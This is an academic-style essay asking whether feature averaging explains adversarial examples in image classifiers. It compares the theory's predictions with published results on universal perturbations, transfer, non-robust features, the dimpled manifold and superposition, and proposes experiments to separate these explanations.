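Attacks that exploit random weights or unused directions depend on the network's random initialization. Two independent random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a step along one network's attack direction would barely move the input along another's.

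A further test would be to project an attacked input back onto the subspace of the data. This would undo an attack in the unused directions but leave an attack along S₊ − S₋ unchanged, because the cluster centres lie within that subspace.

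## Do real adversarial examples look as the theory predicts?

Real image classifiers have universal perturbations, and these often fool other networks too, as feature averaging predicts. But the shortest perturbations that fool a network on a single photograph are far too short for averaging alone to explain. Other explanations drawn from experiments, including non-robust features and superposition, account for some of the same observations.

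If ordinary training makes image classifiers average the features of each class, five things should be true:

1. One perturbation changes the predicted class of most inputs.
2. The same perturbation works on other networks trained on the same data.
3. The perturbation points along the difference between the class averages.
4. A network is more fragile when each class contains more hidden subclasses.
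5. Widening the network or adding training data does not make it more robust.

### One perturbation for most photographs

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm to find a single perturbation that would fool an ImageNet classifier on most photographs. The algorithm works through 10,000 training images. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, it adds the smallest extra change that succeeds, then shortens the perturbation if it exceeds 4% of the length of an average image.

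They tested six networks on 50,000 images that the search had not used. The perturbations changed the predicted labels of 82% (GoogLeNet) to 90% (VGG-16) of the images, while random perturbations of the same length changed the labels of only about 10%. A search that used 500 images, fewer than one per class, produced a perturbation that changed GoogLeNet's predicted label on more than 30% of new images.

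An attacker has to reverse the sign of the perturbation for one of the classes when there are only two, but with 1,000 classes a single vector can push almost every image towards the same class. The results roughly matched this, with most of the altered images ending up in a few "dominant" classes.

The lengths fit the theory less well. Suppose each class has g clusters, and the network's output for a class is the inner product of the input with the sum of that class's centres. Adding a multiple of one class's sum to every input fools the network when the added vector has length √(d/g). An attack made for a single input can also subtract a multiple of the correct class's sum, which reduces the required length to √(d/(2g)). The universal perturbation should therefore be only about 1.4 times as long as the individual one.

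In real networks the ratio is much larger. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimated the shortest perturbation for each image separately. Its method treats the network as linear near the image, steps to the closest class boundary of this approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The average length was 0.27% of the image's length for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet, so the universal perturbations were about 15 and 21 times as long. These ratios are rough, because the universal search looked for a perturbation within the limit, not the shortest one. Still, the shortest attacks do not seem to use the universal direction.

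The 2016 paper compared the directions of the shortest attacks on many images. In an averaged network with two classes, these directions would all be parallel. In CaffeNet they varied, but mostly within a small subspace. A random perturbation chosen from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind fooled the network on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a completely random one.

Training against universal perturbations removed only part of the weakness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the network VGG-F for five more passes through the data, adding one of ten universal perturbations to about half of the images. A new universal perturbation, limited in how much it could change each pixel, then fooled the network on 76% of images, down from 94% before this training. Further rounds of training brought no improvement. If the fragility came from one or a few fixed directions, this training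 should have removed much more of it.

### Transfer between networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the same six networks to test transfer. They computed a universal perturbation for each network, changing each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels, and applied it to the other five. These perturbations changed the labels of 39% to 74% of images on the other networks, compared with 78% to 94% on the network each was made for.

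The second prediction is partly right. All the networks learned from ImageNet, and perturbations made for one clearly weaken the others. But in the theory, the cluster data completely determine the attack direction, so perturbations should transfer almost perfectly. Instead, transfer depended on how similar the networks were. Perturbations transferred between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19 worked on about 73% of images, while those made for GoogLeNet worked on at most 46% on any other network.

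Transfer is also weak evidence for averaging in particular, because any explanation in which the data determine the attack direction predicts it.

### The direction of the attack

Taken literally, the third prediction looks doubtful for photographs. The average of many photographs is a blur, so the difference between two class averages is also smooth. But adversarial perturbations usually look like fine-grained noise.

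In the 2016 experiments, the average of all the images and the sum of many individual attacks were both much weaker perturbations than the universal one. Neither result settles whether real adversarial examples look as the theory predicts, because the average of all images is not a difference between classes, and attacks on images of different classes would largely cancel in a sum even in an averaged network.

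The prediction is more plausible for the features inside a network, where images of the same class lie closer together. A direct test would measure the angle between the change an attack causes in a late layer and the difference between the two classes' average features. To support averaging, the test would also have to show that the attack moves the input along all the subclasses of a class at once, because a single direction for each class would produce the same angle even without subclasses.

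### Subclasses, width and training data

Li and colleagues' comparison of two and ten labels agrees with the fourth prediction, but it changed the labels on the same images. A more direct experiment would keep two labels and vary the number of subclasses. For example, it could build each class from 1, 2, 5, 10 or 50 of CIFAR-100's fine classes and test whether the robust radius shrinks like 1/√k.

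The evidence for the fifth prediction is fairly good in two-layer networks, since neither extra width nor extra data helped in the experiments described earlier. The evidence from deep networks is less direct. In the *DeepFool* measurements, the more accurate of two networks was less robust on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but on handwritten digits the more accurate network was more robust. ImageNet also has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, yet its networks failed at relative perturbation lengths about ten times smaller. Better accuracy and more data therefore do not guarantee robustness, but these comparisons do not isolate the effect of width or data, because the architecture, number of classes and image size also change.

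### How short are real adversarial perturbations?

With k clusters, the averaged network's critical radius, √(d/k), is 1/√k of the length of a cluster centre, so a perturbation of 1% of that length requires 10,000 clusters. If the network has a separate output for each of many labels, the fraction is 1/√(2g), where g is the number of clusters per label, and a 1% perturbation requires 5,000 clusters per label.

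The table applies both formulas to the average lengths that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured. The networks they tested all had ten or more labels, so the last column is the fairer comparison.

| Network | Data | Perturbation, relative to the image | Clusters needed with two classes | Clusters needed per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 20% | 25 | 12 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 11% | 83 | 41 |
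| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 1,100 | 560 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 1,900 | 950 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.27% | 137,000 | 69,000 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.19% | 277,000 | 139,000 |

For handwritten digits, the numbers are believable. There could well be a few dozen distinct ways to write a 7.

The implied cluster counts are hard to accept for CIFAR-10. Each label has 5,000 training images, so each cluster would contain only five to nine of them. The ten labels together would need at least 5,600 orthogonal centres, but the images have only 3,072 dimensions.

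For ImageNet, they are impossible. Each label has about 1,300 training images, and the theory would require at least 69,000 clusters per label.

The true numbers would be higher, because better attacks find shorter perturbations. *DeepFool* dates from 2015. *AttackBench* (2024), which compares 102 attack implementations, ranks two versions of it among the five worst Euclidean attacks on CIFAR-10. The benchmark scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result achieved by any attack. The two versions of *DeepFool* scored 41% and 32%, while the best attack scored 93%. Four of the benchmark's five CIFAR-10 networks had defences, so the gap may be smaller on undefended networks.

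Measuring image length differently would not make the theory fit. Photographs share a lot of brightness that is unrelated to their class. If removing it halved the length of every image, the theory would require a quarter as many clusters, but ImageNet would still need at least 17,000 per label.

Some of the theory's assumptions probably fail as well. Every input in the cluster model lies close to a cluster centre, where the network's output is large. Many photographs may lie much closer to a class boundary, so a short perturbation is enough to change the predicted class even without averaging. Deep networks can also amplify a small change from layer to layer, an effect that a two-layer model leaves out.

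Theories of networks with random weights give a better estimate for photographs. They predict a perturbation of about 1/√d of the input's length, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is 1.8% for CIFAR-10 and about 0.26% for an ImageNet network with 150,000 input values, both close to the measured lengths. For the digits, the estimate is 3.6%, which is three to six times too small. Trained networks are not random, so the agreement for photographs may be a coincidence, but it suggests that near-linearity in high dimensions contributes to the fragility.

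Averaging can therefore be at most one of several causes. If each ImageNet label had 100 clusters, averaging would explain a perturbation of about 7% of the image's length. The measured perturbations are 26 to 37 times shorter than that.

### Non-robust features in the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples come from the data themselves. They argued that images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy does not prevent it from relying on them.

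In their best-known experiment, they perturb each training image so that a network assigns it to a wrong class, then relabel the image with that class. To a person, almost the whole data set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it learns to classify unaltered images correctly, so the perturbations must contain real information about the classes.

A calculation with the Gaussian clusters shows that feature averaging would produce the same result. Suppose we take 1,000 training points from ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, give each point a random new label, and move it a distance of 20 along S₊ − S₋ toward that label. This distance is slightly more than the 17.5 that the averaged network withstands.

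Adding up the altered points of class +1 and subtracting those of class −1 gives a linear classifier. The original points contribute about 10 copies of each centre, with a random sign because their labels are random. The perturbations contribute about 114 copies of each centre, all with the correct sign. The classifier therefore gets nearly every new, unaltered point right, although about half of its training labels were wrong. In 2024, Kumano and colleagues developed a theory of learning from perturbations for two-layer networks.

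The relabelling experiment therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations. In the cluster model, every centre is a robust feature by itself, because only a perturbation of order √d can erase it. The network creates a non-robust feature by adding the robust ones together. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks may similarly merge many localized, meaningful features into one that predicts the class but is easy to reverse.

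Training a network on classes with a single narrow subclass each, such as one breed of dog and one model of truck, could separate the two explanations. If averaging causes the fragility, this network should be much more robust, because there is nothing left to average. If the images contain non-robust features, such as faint textures, the network can still learn them and should remain fragile.

### The dimpled manifold

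Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed the dimpled manifold model in 2021. Natural images occupy only a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. According to the model, training first moves the boundary between the classes close to this surface, then bends it into shallow dimples around the training images. An image is then very close to the boundary in the direction perpendicular to the surface, so a short step in that direction changes the class the network assigns to it.

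Averaging also predicts that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, so checking whether they do is not enough. An attack along S₊ − S₋ moves the input slightly towards every cluster of the other class at once, which creates points that no cluster produces.

A better test would restrict attacks to the 216 dimensions that contain most of CIFAR-10's variance. If the restricted attacks are almost as short as unrestricted ones, averaging is the better explanation. If they have to be much longer, the dimpled manifold model is more plausible.

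### Superposition

A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so each feature slightly activates others. This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, because only a few features are active at a time and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove small errors. But an attacker can slightly activate many features whose interference adds up.

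In both superposition and averaging, many small changes combine into a large one, but the causes differ. A network uses superposition because it has too few dimensions for its features. The averaged network has enough neurons to represent every cluster separately but does not do so.

Elhage and colleagues first suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples in 2022. They trained small networks to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. As superposition developed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field.

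*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended this experiment to networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features active less often increased both superposition and vulnerability. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so the networks represented fewer features per dimension. Vulnerability did not always rise with superposition, however, and dropped temporarily when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs.

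They also studied ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. Because nobody knows the true features of such a network, they used sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a layer's activity into a small number of features at a time. These autoencoders reconstructed robust networks' activity more accurately, which may mean that robust networks have less superposition. In the last group of layers, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. However, feature averaging might also make an attack activate many features, and the researchers could not change superposition directly in a real network.

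*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition with non-robust features. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. In all four settings tested, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features after adversarial training. In two of those settings, it dropped none after ordinary training. The design made this outcome likely, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones. A small perturbation could easily hide a weak feature, and ignoring that feature added very little to the squared error.

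*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides the most precise test. In its synthetic task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network passes the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The attacks found by gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the best attack calculated from the geometry.

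The way networks arrange the classes explains why only some attacks transfer between them. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data made every network arrange the classes almost identically, 98% transferred. This could explain the partial transfer between ImageNet classifiers, whose arrangements may be similar but not identical.

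When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network gave each class a direction perpendicular to the others. None of 1,000 attempted attacks then changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer.

Image classifiers showed a weaker version of this pattern. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also changed the outputs for unrelated classes such as horse and ship. On CIFAR-10, the interference between classes predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class.

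*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the networks' adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly constant when the layer was wider. So although interference in the last layer can shape an attack, it is not the only thing that makes an attack possible. Stevinson and colleagues likewise conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

### Separating superposition from averaging

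Adding dimensions to a layer should show whether its fragility comes from superposition or averaging. Fragility from superposition should disappear once the layer has enough dimensions for all its features, as it did in the synthetic task, while fragility from averaging should remain, as it did when Vardi and colleagues widened their two-layer networks.

To apply this test to a real network, researchers would have to measure how many dimensions the network uses, because a layer can have many neurons and still use few dimensions. In one of the vision transformers without a narrow layer, strong weight decay concentrated 95% of the variance in six of a possible 384 dimensions. The interference between classes then predicted the side effects of attacks much better than it did under weak weight decay.

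Adversarial training offers another way to test whether superposition or averaging causes the fragility. If superposition does, the network should become robust by representing fewer features. If averaging does, the network has to split each average into separate features, so the number of features should rise.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found both effects. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate the effective number of features, a count that gives little weight to features that are rarely or weakly active, and measured how this count changed as they strengthened adversarial training.

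The number of features usually rose with two classes, sometimes doubling, but often fell with ten, by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many.

Averaging would predict the increase with two classes if each class contained several subclasses, but superposition alone would not. The decrease in narrow networks and on harder tasks fits superposition better. Different causes may therefore dominate in different networks, or even in different layers of the same one.

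But this evidence is indirect, because the count does not identify the features. Bereska and colleagues also warn that the count depends on the quality of the autoencoders and is more reliable for comparisons than as an absolute number. They suggest training a single autoencoder on both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained network, so that researchers can match the features of the two. If the ordinary network averages features, one of its features that responds to a whole class should correspond to several features in the robust network, each responding to a single subclass.
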